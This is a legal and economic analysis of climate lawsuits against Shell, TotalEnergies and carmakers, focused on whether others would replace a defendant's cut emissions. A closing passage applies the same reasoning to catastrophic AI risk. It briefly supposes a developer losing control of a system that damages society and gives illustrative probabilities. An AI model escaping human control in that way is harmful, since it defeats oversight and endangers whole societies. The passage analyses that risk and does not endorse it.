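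Finally, Shell said that the order would distort competition in the oil and gas market. The court answered that Shell had not given any details, and that other companies would also have to contribute because world extraction has to fall. The court did not address how this argument is connected to the one about substitution. The more of Shell's oil its rivals replace, the more business Shell loses to them for each tonne of emissions avoided. At a replacement rate of 0.8, Shell would give up five barrels for every barrel that the world did not burn. The court's reply concerned what the rivals ought to do, but its order did not bind them. The court accepted that the order might curb the group's growth. But Shell had not explained how heavy the burden would be, even when the court asked, and the court gave more weight to the threat to Dutch residents than to Shell's commercial interests.

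Legal Planet's *Another Historic Climate Court Ruling in the Netherlands* (2021) criticised the court for too quickly dismissing the likelihood that consumers would switch to other providers. It predicted that higher courts would overturn most of the judgment, leaving an order only for Shell's direct emissions and for those of its suppliers and end-users in the Netherlands. The appeal court went further and dismissed every claim, though it agreed that Shell has a duty.

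### The Court of Appeal's distinction between selling and producing

The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) rejected the scope 3 claim because it could not derive a percentage for Shell from the science, and only then considered replacement as a possible additional reason. *Background of the Shell litigation*, a note by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, calls the replacement argument central to the ruling, which is a little strong, since the claim would have failed without it. But the argument matters for the next appeal, because Milieudefensie now has to overturn both grounds to revive the claim.

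Shell divided its effectiveness argument into a demand side and a supply side. On the demand side, it argued that its scope 3 emissions are its customers' direct emissions. Customers decide what energy they use, how much and from whom, it said, and Shell merely supplies what they want, "in step with society". The court said that this argument "does not hold water". European legislation on company reporting and due diligence and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) guidelines for multinational companies presuppose that a company bears some responsibility for scope 3. Shell had also set itself scope 3 targets, which would make little sense if it had no influence over those emissions. A duty would not make Shell liable for its customers' lawful behaviour, because it would concern Shell's own actions.

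Shell did better on the supply side. Only about a third of its reported scope 3 emissions came from oil and gas it produced itself. The rest came from fuel that it bought from other companies and resold. Shell could therefore obey an order to cut scope 3 emissions by reselling less of that fuel. Another trader would take its place, and the fuel would still be produced and burned.

This gap in the order was large. Suppose Shell's scope 3 emissions are 900 million tonnes, of which 300 million come from its own oil and gas and 600 million from resale. A 45% cut is 405 million tonnes. Shell could make that cut by giving up about two thirds of its resale business, without reducing its own production. Closing all its wells would not be enough, because that would save only 300 million tonnes.

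The Court of Appeal based this on a procedural rule, Article 3:303 of the Dutch Civil Code, which requires a claimant to have a sufficient interest in its claim. A judge can test this by comparing the situation with and without the order, and the claim fails if the order would not benefit the claimant. The District Court had recognised the same requirement but thought its earlier remarks on replacement showed that it was met. The Court of Appeal looked for a benefit to the people the claimants represented, the residents of the Netherlands and the Wadden Sea region. It had to assume that Shell could comply by reselling less fuel, because Milieudefensie had not appealed against the part of the 2021 judgment that allowed this.

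Both sides brought evidence on whether other traders would take over. Richard Druce, an economist at the consultancy NERA, gave evidence for Shell about Enron, a large oil and gas trader that went bankrupt in 2001. Its collapse affected the oil spot market for only a few months, which suggested that other traders had quickly taken over its business.

Milieudefensie replied that Shell's trading arm does far more than Enron did. It owns tankers, refineries and storage terminals, lends money to independent producers and helps customers insure against price changes. Milieudefensie put Enron's margin at about $1 a barrel and Shell's at about $86. The court found this comparison invalid because the $86 also had to cover Shell's exploration and production costs. More importantly, the order did not require Shell to close its trading arm. Shell could sell less fuel and still rent its tankers and storage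 to whoever sold the fuel in its place.

Two climate scientists, Erickson and Green, supported Milieudefensie by arguing that a constraint or a higher cost anywhere between the well and the customer could raise the final price. They cited research which found that if the United States stopped issuing extraction licences, world consumption would fall by 20 to 60% of the lost American production. The court set this argument aside because a limit on one company's sales differs from a limit on production across a region as large as the United States, and because other companies can make up for a limit on sales more easily than for one on production. It also dismissed as too speculative the suggestion that an order would signal to investors that they should be more careful with fossil fuels.

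The court agreed with the District Court that every reduction helps, which it considered consistent with the Supreme Court's ruling in Urgenda. But it said that an order against one company does not necessarily produce a reduction. This distinction is sound, because each tonne emitted adds warming, so an order limits warming only if it lowers total emissions.

Selling a field can have the same effect as giving up resale. In September 2021, four months after the District Court's order, Shell agreed to sell its oil business in the Permian Basin in Texas to ConocoPhillips for $9.5 billion. Whatever the reasons for the sale, it removed the field's emissions from Shell's accounts and left the wells in production under a new owner. A company can move closer to any target that counts only its own emissions by selling fields that keep producing.

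However, the court did not find that other producers would replace the oil Shell pumps. It said that limiting production may reduce emissions, but that the claimants had not shown that limiting sales would. Both courts had the same range of 0.2 to 0.6 before them, and the burden of proof explains much of why they used it differently. In 2021 Shell had not proved that substitution would be perfect, while in 2024 the claimants had not proved that it would be less than perfect for a resale business.

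### How much of a withheld barrel other producers replace

The range both courts discussed comes from simple economics. An elasticity measures how strongly a quantity responds to its price. If a 10% price rise makes people buy 3% less oil, the elasticity of demand is 0.3, ignoring the minus sign. If the same rise makes producers pump 4% more, the elasticity of supply is 0.4. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels a day and one producer withholds 1 million of them.

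1. At the old price, buyers want 100 million barrels but producers offer only 99 million, so the price goes up.
2. Each 1% on the price adds about 0.4 million barrels of supply from other producers and removes 0.3 million barrels of demand, which closes 0.7 million of the gap.
3. To close the whole gap of 1 million, the price has to rise by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43%.
4. At that price, other producers pump 0.57 million barrels more and consumers use 0.43 million fewer.

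The replacement rate is therefore 0.57. Writing D for the elasticity of demand and S for that of supply, the general result is:

Fall in consumption per barrel withheld = D ÷ (D + S)

Replacement rate = S ÷ (D + S)

Only the ratio between the two elasticities matters. The table shows what different values imply.

| Situation | Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Replacement rate | Barrels not consumed per barrel withheld |
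|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the published range | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The example above | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| High end of the published range | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Rivals cannot pump any more | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rivals can pump any amount at the old price | 0.3 | Infinite | 1 | 0 |
| Customers buy the same amount at any price | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The pairs of elasticities for the two ends of the range are only illustrations, since many other pairs would give the same ratios.

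Perfect substitution is the limiting case in the last two rows. It requires either that rivals can expand output without limit at the same cost per barrel or that consumers buy the same amount of oil at any price. Neither condition holds in the oil market over decades. Over months the market can come close, because OPEC countries keep some wells idle and could pump just enough to hold the price where it was. But a few governments would have to choose to do this, and they could just as easily let the price rise.

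Economists disagree about the size of the elasticities because they cannot observe them directly and have to infer them from past prices, which reflect changes in both demand and supply. Published estimates of how much of a withheld barrel other producers would replace therefore range from two fifths to four fifths. Even the highest estimate is well short of full replacement.

Erickson and Lazarus's estimate in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets and greenhouse gas emissions* (2014) also falls within the range. They calculated that each extra barrel of oil produced would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels, because it would lower the price slightly. They estimated that the pipeline, which would carry oil from the Canadian tar sands, would add anything from almost nothing to 110 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, depending on whether it led to more production.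 If the oil would have left Canada by rail anyway, the pipeline would replace the trains and emissions would barely change. If it allowed companies to open new wells, most of each extra barrel would add to world consumption. A pipeline is a service between producer and customer, much like Shell's resale business.

The formula also helps to judge the Court of Appeal's two objections to Erickson and Green, of which the one about size is weaker. In the formula, a small cut changes the price by a tiny amount, but others still replace the same fraction of it. If a company pumps 1,000 barrels fewer, the price rises by about 0.0014%, too little to detect, and consumption still falls by 430 barrels on average. The objection that one company is much smaller than the United States is close to the small-share argument, which the court had no sympathy for. It would be a good objection only if the market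 had slack that absorbed small cuts, for instance if OPEC held the price steady. Shell might be able to prove that, but it would need evidence other than its size.

The objection is much stronger for sales than for production. When a producer leaves oil in the ground, rivals have to find and pump other oil, which costs more with each barrel. A rival replacing a trader only has to buy and resell oil that is already available, so rivals can expand their trading at almost no extra cost (fifth row of the table).

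Consumption would still fall if losing Shell made trading more expensive for everybody. Suppose it added ten cents to the cost of delivering each barrel, with oil at $80. Buyers and producers would share the extra cost, and on the elasticities above consumption would drop by about 0.02%, or 21,000 barrels a day. Burning a barrel releases about 0.4 tonnes of CO2, so emissions would fall by about 3 million tonnes a year. A claimant who wanted to rely on this effect would need evidence that costs would rise. The court faulted Erickson and Green for not explaining how limiting one company's sales would raise the price to consumers.

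The effect on emissions also depends on what replaces the lost sales. Shell sells a lot of gas, and some customers who lose it will burn coal instead, which releases about 1.7 times as much CO2 for the same heat. If coal replaced more than about three fifths of the lost gas, world emissions would rise, leaving aside methane leaks and the efficiency of power stations. This is one way an order could be counterproductive, as Shell says it would be. If customers turned to wind power or better insulation, emissions would fall as intended. The replacement rate for gas therefore has to include other fuels as well as other sellers.

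Cuts in demand are partly offset too, as Shell's cuts in supply would be. If a country uses a barrel less, the price falls slightly and people elsewhere use a little more. With the same elasticities, world consumption then falls by 0.57 of a barrel, not a whole one. The 12% average offset in the first Urgenda ruling was this kind of effect. A rule that excused every defendant whose cuts others partly replace would therefore excuse governments as well as oil companies. Partial replacement makes a cut less effective, which may affect how much a court should demand and at what cost, but it doesn't make the cut pointless.

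### New mines and the claim that they add nothing

Courts have considered the production version of the argument mainly in disputes over whether a company may open or extend a mine. In these cases, the developer argues that its coal will replace someone else's, so the mine will add little or nothing to world emissions. Under the formula, a new tonne would raise consumption by the same fraction of a tonne that a withheld tonne would lower it. Judges in three countries have refused to assume that this fraction is zero.

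In Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning (2019), which Canada's Supreme Court later cited on small sources of emissions, a company wanted to dig an open-cut coal mine in a New South Wales valley. It argued that if the court refused, steelmakers would get coking coal from other mines. Chief Judge Preston found that the company had not proved this. He added that a real mine with unacceptable effects does not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine might have the same effects. This second reason resembles the Dutch idea of partial responsibility, since it would apply even if a rival mine were quite likely. Climate was only part of why the company lost, because the judge also objected to the mine's effects on the valley's scenery and community.

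WildEarth Guardians v Bureau of Land Management (2017) concerned four leases for about 2 billion tons of coal in Wyoming, which would extend two mines that supplied roughly a fifth of American coal. The bureau, which manages federal land, had found that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference to national emissions, because power stations would get the same amount of coal elsewhere. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that this assumption was irrational and that the bureau had no evidence for it. Taking so much coal off the market would raise its price, and some power stations would then use other fuels. But the court left the leases in place and only told the bureau to redo its analysis, so an agency that properly estimated how much of the coal would be replaced could still approve a mine.

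In England, the government gave permission in December 2022 for a mine at Whitehaven in Cumbria that would produce coking coal for steelmaking. The developer said the coal would replace American coal and the mine would add no net emissions. In September 2024 the High Court cancelled the permission. Mr Justice Holgate held that the assumption of no net increase was legally flawed. The government had also failed to assess the emissions from burning the coal. The UK Supreme Court had required an assessment of this kind three months earlier, in a case about an oil well in Surrey.

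Developers and governments lost these cases partly because their position depended on the claim that other suppliers would replace the fuel. Preston put the burden of proving it on the mining company, and the American judges looked for evidence in the bureau's files. In the Shell appeal, by contrast, the claimants had to show that the order they sought would help. A company can therefore lose when it seeks permission for a project and win, on the same economic evidence, when someone seeks an order against it.

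### The appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court

Milieudefensie took the Shell case to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands, which heard the parties on 22 May 2026. Milieudefensie asked for a legally binding reduction target, and Shell replied that such a target would be ineffective and counterproductive (Alliance News, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court*, 2026). The parties' written replies followed on 17 July.

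*Pleitnota* (Fruytier and Cox, 2026), the speaking notes for Milieudefensie, summarises Shell's position as two arguments. The energy security argument is that the world will need oil and gas for a long time, demand is still growing, and Shell meets it. The effectiveness argument is that if Shell does not meet the demand, others will. On this view, governments should regulate the energy system, citizens and businesses should change what they consume, and Shell will adapt its supply in response.

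Milieudefensie says Shell contradicts itself, and Shell's two arguments do conflict if it presses both fully. If rivals replace every barrel that Shell withholds, nobody goes without energy. A cut by Shell can endanger the supply only if rivals leave some of those barrels unreplaced, in which case emissions fall. In the formula, the energy that customers lose and the fuel that the world does not burn are the same barrels, so at a replacement rate of 0.57 both amount to 0.43 of what Shell withholds.

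Shell could plead in the alternative, arguing that an order would have no effect but that any effect it did have would be harmful. It could also argue that the two claims apply at different times, since a sudden cut might cause shortages for a year or two before other producers caught up. Neither reply lets Shell claim both full replacement and a lasting shortage. The District Court took a different approach to energy supply in 2021, holding that access to affordable energy matters but that the world has to provide it within the climate targets.

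Fruytier spent most of his part of the argument on why Shell has a duty of its own. He told the court that Shell's CO2 emissions exceed those of every country except China, the United States, India and Russia. The comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is, because Shell's figure must include its customers' emissions, which are also counted in the totals of the countries where those customers live. He also said that oil and gas cause 48% of world CO2 emissions, so no solution is possible unless large oil companies contribute.

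He also argued that governments cannot solve the problem by regulation alone, as Shell wanted them to. Multinational companies operate in so many countries that no single state can regulate them effectively, and they can move if they dislike the rules. Shell moved its headquarters from The Hague to London in 2022. Thirty-four years of international climate policy had not closed this gap, so the UN and the OECD had written climate standards under which companies themselves are expected to reduce emissions from their production, products and value chains.

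These points answer Shell's claim that it may wait for governments, but they don't show that an order would lower emissions. The Court of Appeal agreed that Shell has a duty but still found that the claimants had no interest in this particular order. The standards could still help indirectly. Every company is expected to make the same effort under them, so Milieudefensie can argue, as the District Court did, that a judge should not assume rivals will ignore them. But the traders and producers most likely to take over Shell's business may be those that feel least bound by voluntary standards.

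The Supreme Court does not hear new evidence. It decides whether the lower court applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons, so it will probably take as given that other traders would step in. The open legal question is what article 3:303 requires. The court could hold, as the Court of Appeal assumed, that a claimant must show that world emissions would fall. It could instead hold that people threatened by a danger have a sufficient interest in each contributor doing its part. That would extend the reasoning of Urgenda to a case where others replace the emissions, a large step because the State in Urgenda never proved that others would fully offset the Dutch cut.

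Before the judges decide, an independent adviser to the court, called an Advocate General, publishes an opinion that they may follow or reject. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts the opinion between October 2026 and March 2027 and the judgment between April and September 2027, a little later than Setzer and Merner's estimate.

### Orders that do not depend on sales

The Paris Judicial Court ordered TotalEnergies to address its customers' emissions in its risk plan. This order avoids the difficulty that defeated Milieudefensie on appeal. A 2017 French law requires such a plan to identify the serious risks that a company's activities pose to people and the environment, and to set out measures against them.

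No competitor can write TotalEnergies' plan for it, so a judge can require one without asking how the oil market would respond. The order resembles the Hague court's answer to Shell's demand-side argument because both treat customers' emissions as partly the company's concern. But the order achieves less by itself, because a plan lowers emissions only if the company then acts differently. If the claimants later complain that its measures are too weak, TotalEnergies could argue that producing less would only help its rivals.

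Milieudefensie has chosen a more direct route in a second case against Shell. The claim concerns Shell's plans to extract and sell more oil and gas, according to Drimble's Dutch news report *Milieudefensie komt met dagvaarding in tweede zaak tegen Shell*. Milieudefensie says that Shell has an interest in 700 new fields where extraction has not begun. It relies on the 2024 judgment, in which the Court of Appeal indicated that investing in new oil and gas production may breach Shell's duty of care, as Lexxion reports.

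This claim fits the economics much better, because if a court orders Shell to leave a field undeveloped, Shell cannot comply by reselling less of other companies' oil. Burning the oil from a field of 100 million barrels would release about 40 million tonnes of CO2. On the published range of 0.2 to 0.6, leaving it in the ground would reduce world emissions by 8 to 24 million tonnes, compared with the 11 million tonnes a year at issue at the end of the Urgenda case. The claimants would still have to persuade a judge that the range applies to a single field, which is uncertain given the Court of Appeal's remark about the size of the United States. They would also need an order that covers any sale of Shell's interest in the field, because a buyer that developed the field would replace every barrel.

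## How courts decide how much a defendant must cut

A court that rejects the drop-in-the-ocean defence has found that the defendant must cut its emissions, but it still has to decide by how much. Claimants often lose on this question because almost every defendant is already doing something. The Dutch State was already heading for a cut of about 17% when Urgenda first won, and Shell had its own climate targets. To get more than the defendant already plans, a claimant must show that the plan falls short of a specific figure or some other standard.

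### From "its part" to 25%

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands left politicians to decide how to divide the effort, but said that a judge can sometimes identify the lower limit of a state's fair share, called the minimum fair share (6.3). To find a limit above zero, a judge needs wide agreement among states and international organisations, backed by climate science. The agreement need not be binding, since it serves only as common ground for interpreting the European Convention.

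Because people have a right to an effective remedy, judges must look for objective grounds for a concrete standard (6.4). The state must be able to show that its policy keeps it above the lower limit (6.5). But the court also told judges to be restrained and to find a breach only in clear-cut cases (6.6).

People who disagree about the right amount can still agree on a minimum. If three governments propose cuts of 25%, 30% and 40%, all three support cutting at least 25%. A judge can therefore order 25% without deciding which of them is right.

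The Dutch range came from the IPCC's 2007 report. In one of its scenarios, which offered a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C, the developed countries listed in Annex I of the climate convention cut their emissions from 1990 levels by 25 to 40% by 2020 and by 80 to 95% by 2050. The scenario had already divided the effort between these countries and the rest of the world, using the convention's principles on responsibility and capability, so the judges did not have to decide the split themselves.

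Governments then endorsed the range at a series of climate conferences. The Bali conference referred to the scenario in 2007. At Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol urged developed countries to raise their targets, individually or jointly, to match the range. At Durban in 2011 they spoke of "at least" 25 to 40%, and the conferences in Doha, Warsaw, Lima and Paris repeated that cuts of that size were needed. None of these decisions was binding, but the court treated the repetition as evidence of a high degree of consensus (7.2.11).

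The judges drew the figure from climate science and the State's own earlier policy, as well as from the conference texts it had signed. However, governments may endorse such figures because they are not binding. The court itself noted that states keep these agreements non-binding for political reasons, including negotiation strategy (6.2). A government that has seen a judge turn a conference text into an order may be less willing to sign the next one.

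The State argued that the IPCC's next report (2013–2014) had superseded the range because it contained no figure for 2020. The court replied that the newer scenarios largely assumed later removing greenhouse gases from the air with technology that did not exist on a sufficient scale, and that relying on them would conflict with the precautionary principle (7.2.5).

The State's better argument was that the range applied to the developed countries as a group. If ten equal emitters must cut 25% between them, one can cut 16% as long as the other nine each cut 26%. The court answered that the climate treaties make each state responsible individually. States may agree to pool their cuts, but the State had not claimed such an agreement for this range (7.3.2). It also had not explained why the Netherlands should do less than average when its income per head was far above the group's average and its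 emissions per head were very high. The Netherlands therefore had to make at least the average cut. Romania, also in the group, could have argued for less, so the reasoning does not require a 25% cut from every developed country.

The State's record also counted against it. The government had adopted a 30% target in its 2007 climate programme, according to the University of Victoria, and in October 2009 a minister wrote that a cut of 25 to 40% was needed to keep the 2°C goal credibly within reach. After lowering the target, the State argued that it could make up the difference by cutting faster after 2020. The court pointed out that later cuts would be larger, costlier and riskier, and the State had not said what measures it would take to catch up (7.4.3, 7.4.6). The State had also based its 49% target for 2030 on a straight line towards 95% in 2050. When the Court of Appeal asked, the State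 conceded that the same line implied a 28% cut by 2020.

The court therefore called 25% an "absolute minimum" (7.5.1), and the State had to meet it because it had not justified a lower figure. The State could have avoided this duty by proving that the burden was impossible or disproportionate. It cited only the short time left and the competitive position of Dutch companies, and the court found neither persuasive (7.5.3).

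Ordering the State to cut emissions by a set amount also avoided a constitutional problem. Dutch judges may not order the legislature to pass a law with particular content, but they may order the State to achieve a result and leave the choice of measures to the government (8.2.4 to 8.2.7). If Urgenda had asked for a law closing the coal plants, the judges could not have ordered it.

### What happened in 2020

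The Netherlands met the target by the end of 2020, according to *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*, a case note by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that works on democracy. The government had ordered the Hemweg coal plant to close by December 2019 instead of 2024, explicitly linking the decision to the 2018 appeal ruling. In March 2020 it raised that year's green energy subsidy from €2 billion to €4 billion to help reach the target.

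The pandemic also helped. Emissions rose again after the lockdowns, which is part of why the cut fell back below 25% in later years. Nobody can say exactly how much of the 2020 cut was due to the order, but it was probably a small part, since the forecast had already reached 23% in 2018.

The later rise did not breach the order, which set a level only for the end of 2020. Any target for a single date has this weakness, because warming depends on total emissions over time. Suppose a company emits 100 million tonnes a year and must halve that within ten years. It would meet the target whether it cut steadily or waited until the last moment, but it would emit about 750 million tonnes over the decade in the first case and 1,000 million in the second.

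### Why the Court of Appeal gave Shell no percentage

The Hague Court of Appeal also found a duty in 2024, and said that more can be expected of Shell than of most companies because it has been a major seller of fossil fuels for over a century. But the court would not order a percentage cut.

For scopes 1 and 2, Shell had already set a target of halving its emissions from 2016 levels by 2030. The court thought this close enough to what the claimants wanted, and saw no sign that Shell was about to breach its duty.

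Setting a reduction for scope 3 emissions was harder. The 45% in the claim was an average for the whole world and every sector, and the court held that it could not apply this to one company because companies can contribute to reductions in different ways. If a factory switches from coal to gas and buys the gas from Shell, Shell's scope 3 emissions go up while the world's go down. The court then looked for a figure for oil and gas alone, but found too little agreement among the sources to derive one for Shell. The lack of a figure was enough to defeat the claim, even without the court's additional finding on replacement.

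In cassation, the claimants reply that a range should suffice, as it did in Urgenda. In its summary of the writ in its second case against Shell, Milieudefensie (2026) complains that the court looked only for a scientific consensus on a specific percentage for Shell, which was logically impossible to find. That criticism is fair if the court wanted a figure for Shell alone, because climate scientists do not study how much one company should cut. It is less fair to the court's search for a figure for the oil and gas sector, which scientists do study.

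A range of possible cuts is little help to claimants if its lower end is small. In 2018 the IPCC described four illustrative pathways for limiting warming to 1.5°C. In the three with little or no overshoot of that limit, world oil use in 2030 is between 3% and 37% below its 2010 level, and gas use is between 25% below and 33% above. A judge who took the lower end of those ranges, as the courts did in Urgenda, would arrive at a 3% cut for oil and no cut for gas.

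The claimants could answer this with another part of Urgenda. The pathway where gas use grows by a third relies on later removing about 400 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air by growing plants, burning them for energy and storing the carbon. The Supreme Court refused to let the Netherlands count on such technology. Without that pathway, the minimum cuts become 13% for oil and 20% for gas. Shell would arguably owe at least those, since more can be expected of it than of most companies. A judge could derive a number this way, though it would be far below 45%.

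Milieudefensie's other complaint concerns the Cellar Hatch criteria, which Dutch judges use to decide whether someone has created an unlawful danger. They come from a 1965 case in which a customer at an Amsterdam café fell through a cellar hatch that a delivery man had left open. A judge considers how serious, foreseeable and likely the harm was, how the person behaved, and how burdensome precautions would have been. Milieudefensie says the Court of Appeal ignored the burden on Shell when it established the duty, and ignored all the criteria when it looked for a reduction percentage.

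A judge can use the criteria to find that the delivery man should have closed the hatch or put a crate in front of it, because each is a specific precaution with a definite cost. But the criteria would not settle whether an oil company such as Shell should cut its emissions by 30% or 40%, since each further tonne does about the same harm and there is no threshold between the two figures. By weighing the costs, a judge could at least rule out a very low figure if Shell could cut more at little expense.

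### No carbon budget for BMW or Mercedes-Benz

German claimants tried another way to get a numerical limit on companies' emissions. Three directors of the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued BMW and Mercedes-Benz to stop them selling new combustion-engine cars after October 2030. They also wanted the court to measure the emissions of cars sold before then against a remaining CO2 budget, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. According to *Q&A zur Entscheidung des Bundesgerichtshofs zum vorzeitigen „Verbrenner-Aus“*, a briefing by the Berlin human rights organisation ECCHR, they based their case on the Neubauer order.

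The Federal Court of Justice dismissed the claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz on 23 March 2026. It held that neither the Paris Agreement nor the Federal Climate Protection Act provides a basis for setting an individual company's emissions budget, according to Morgan Lewis' *German Federal Court of Justice Sets Limits on Private Law Climate Lawsuits* (2026). The judges added that any further climate legislation is up to the legislature, as quoted in electrive's *DUH fails in climate lawsuit against BMW and Mercedes-Benz* (2026). It was undisputed that both companies had complied with all the climate rules that applied to them, according to Climate Case Chart's *No right to early combustion engine phase out* (2026).

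In Neubauer, even the national budget was too uncertain to serve as an exact legal limit. A company's budget would have been a fraction of the national one, and there are many ways to calculate that fraction. Suppose the world's cars may emit another 20 billion tonnes, and a carmaker accounts for 2% of the cars sold, 3% of their emissions and 6% of the industry's revenue. Its budget is 400 million, 600 million or 1.2 billion tonnes, depending on which percentage a judge uses, and no treaty or statute favours any of the three.

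The absence of a statute is a weaker argument on its own, because judges often find duties that no statute contains. In Lliuya, the Hamm court accepted that RWE could be liable without any climate statute. But a court can divide a past harm using estimated shares of past emissions, such as RWE's 0.38%, without deciding who may emit what in future. A budget, by contrast, permits a company to emit a certain amount, which leaves less for everyone else.

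Commentators expect the ruling to have limited effects on other cases. Verfassungsblog (2026) calls the claim very specific and hard to replicate in other legal systems, though it also calls the judges remarkably restrained. According to the title of the ECCHR briefing, pending climate suits are unaffected. Claims for money for past harm, such as the Pakistani farmers' claim, do not depend on a budget.

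### What an amount requires

In Urgenda, the judges could rely on measurable emissions, a limit on the total and a consensus on how to divide the cuts. The table compares the other cases.

| Case | Quantity | Limit | Accepted division | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgenda | The country's yearly emissions | 450 parts per million, for 2°C | 25–40% for developed countries | 25% by the end of 2020 |
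| Shell, 2024 | The company's emissions, including its customers' | The Paris temperature goal | None for a single company | A duty, but no percentage |
| BMW and Mercedes-Benz | Emissions of the cars they sell | National targets and a disputed budget | None for a single company | Claims dismissed |
| Lliuya | The company's past emissions | Not needed | In proportion to past emissions | 0.38% in principle |

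Both unsuccessful claims lacked an established way to divide the required cuts among companies, as there was for countries. When Urgenda reached the Supreme Court, countries had been negotiating over their shares for nearly thirty years, and the IPCC had published scenarios that divided the effort between groups of countries.

Percentage cuts also suit companies less well than countries. National emissions add up to roughly the world total, so a percentage for each country implies a percentage for the world, but the emissions that companies report overlap. When a driver in Germany burns Shell petrol in a BMW, Shell and BMW both count the CO2 in their scope 3 emissions, and Germany counts it too. If all three cut their reported emissions by 45%, the world's emissions would fall by less than the sum of those cuts.

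When there is no agreed way to divide emissions cuts, a judge can sometimes order the defendant to set its own figure. The Dutch court did this in the Bonaire case, and the Paris court's order for TotalEnergies' risk plan is similar. The defendant then has to justify its figure, which gives the claimants a specific number to challenge if it is too low.

### The second case against Shell

Milieudefensie published a summary of its second claim against Shell in April 2026. The claim still includes percentages, but it now also asks the court to forbid particular conduct. The percentages take account of the 2024 judgment. Milieudefensie offers the court three sets, so that a judge who rejects the first can move to a less demanding one:

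| Basis | Base year | Cut by 2035 | Cut by 2040 | Cut by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim: International Energy Agency net-zero scenario, advanced economies | 2022 | Oil 70%, gas 78% | Oil 86%, gas 89% | Oil 98%, gas 98% |
| First alternative: IPCC path for the whole world | 2019 | 65% | 80% | 99% |
| Second alternative: the agency's world path for oil and gas | 2022 | Oil 51%, gas 56% | Oil 71%, gas 76% | Oil 92%, gas 95% |

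The first and third sets separate oil from gas, which partly answers the objection that a global average does not suit a company selling particular fuels. The main claim also reflects the principle that richer parties should do more. But each set comes from one published scenario, or one body's summary of several, so a court that still wants consensus on Shell's share could reject all three.

The claimants also try to close the gaps in the first order. Shell would have to meet the targets in its production and its trading business separately, so it could no longer comply by reselling less of other companies' fuel. It could not count sales of parts of the company towards the targets, or use carbon credits, which are certificates for emissions that somebody else has supposedly avoided. Between target years, its emissions would have to stay on or below a straight line from one target to the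 next.

The order on conduct would stop Shell from producing oil and gas in new fields, meaning those in which it made its final investment decision after 1 January 2022. The date follows a 2021 report in which the International Energy Agency found no need for new fields on its path to net zero. The order would also stop Shell from trading oil and gas from new fields or transferring its stakes in them. According to Milieudefensie, Shell approved 32 new fields between May 2021 and April 2025.

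The claim against new fields avoids the problem of dividing the carbon budget among companies, if its premise is right. Milieudefensie cites research that found that burning the oil, gas and coal from existing fields and mines would already exceed the carbon budget for 1.5°C. If no budget is left for new fields, each company's share for them is zero, whether a judge divides by past emissions, wealth or revenue. An order against new fields is also easier to enforce than a percentage cut, because a court only has to check whether the company is drilling them.

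Timing also matters, because of what the claimants call carbon lock-in. Suppose an oil field costs $35 a barrel to develop and $15 a barrel to run. A company will invest only if it expects a price above $50, but once it has spent the $35, it will keep pumping at any price above $15. A drop in demand that would have prevented the investment may therefore not close the field afterwards.

One way Shell can dispute the premise is to argue for a looser limit. Milieudefensie's own summary gives a remaining budget of 130 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but 690 billion for an 83% chance of staying below 2°C. The claimants answer that governments have since settled on 1.5°C, and that the International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2025.

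The other objection is that a ban on new fields is a way of dividing the carbon budget. It lets companies with existing fields go on producing, while a poor country that has just discovered oil gets nothing. An alternative is to close some old fields early and open a few new ones. A court would still need some support for choosing the ban over this alternative, although the objection is weaker from Shell, which has plenty of existing fields, than from a newcomer.

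The ban on trading is more vulnerable than the ban on drilling, because other traders could sell oil from new fields that Shell does not own. Shell has told the claimants that its climate policy is sufficient and that suits against individual companies are ineffective. Milieudefensie replies that the order would at least end Shell's own breach of duty, whatever others do. It also says Shell could shrink, since at half its size it would still be one of the world's ten largest oil and gas companies.

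## Whether catastrophic AI risk adds up the way emissions do

The Dutch Supreme Court could say that no reduction is negligible because each tonne of CO2 adds about the same warming, whatever other emitters do. An AI developer contributes to the probability of a catastrophe, which is harder to total. The developer might lose control of a system that then does lasting damage to a whole society, or someone might use its model to start a pandemic. Whether one developer's restraint lowers the total probability depends on how the catastrophe would come about. Each developer can have an accident of its own, attackers can misuse whichever model is easiest to misuse, and competition can move work from careful developers to careless ones. The probabilities below are illustrative except where a source is named.

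### Separate accidents

Suppose five developers each run a 2% risk in a given year of a catastrophic accident with their own systems, and an accident at one makes an accident at another no more likely. The world gets through the year only if all five do, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 90.4%. The total risk is therefore 9.6%. For any number of developers with risks p₁, p₂ and so on:

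Total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If one developer halves its risk to 1%, a cut of one percentage point, the total falls by 0.92 points to 8.7%. The rest of the cut makes no difference because it covers cases in which another developer would have caused a catastrophe anyway. The fall in total risk equals the developer's own cut multiplied by the probability that none of the others causes a catastrophe, so the same cut reduces total risk by less when the others are more dangerous.

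| Risk run by each of the other four | Probability that none of them has a catastrophe | Fall in total risk when one developer cuts its own by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 0.92 points |
| 10% | 66% | 0.66 points |
| 20% | 41% | 0.41 points |
| 50% | 6% | 0.06 points |

In the last row, the inaction argument is nearly right. But a developer that relied on it would have to tell the judge that its competitors were almost certain to cause a catastrophe. That claim would be inconsistent with staying in the same business, and it would be a better reason to close the industry than to excuse one company.

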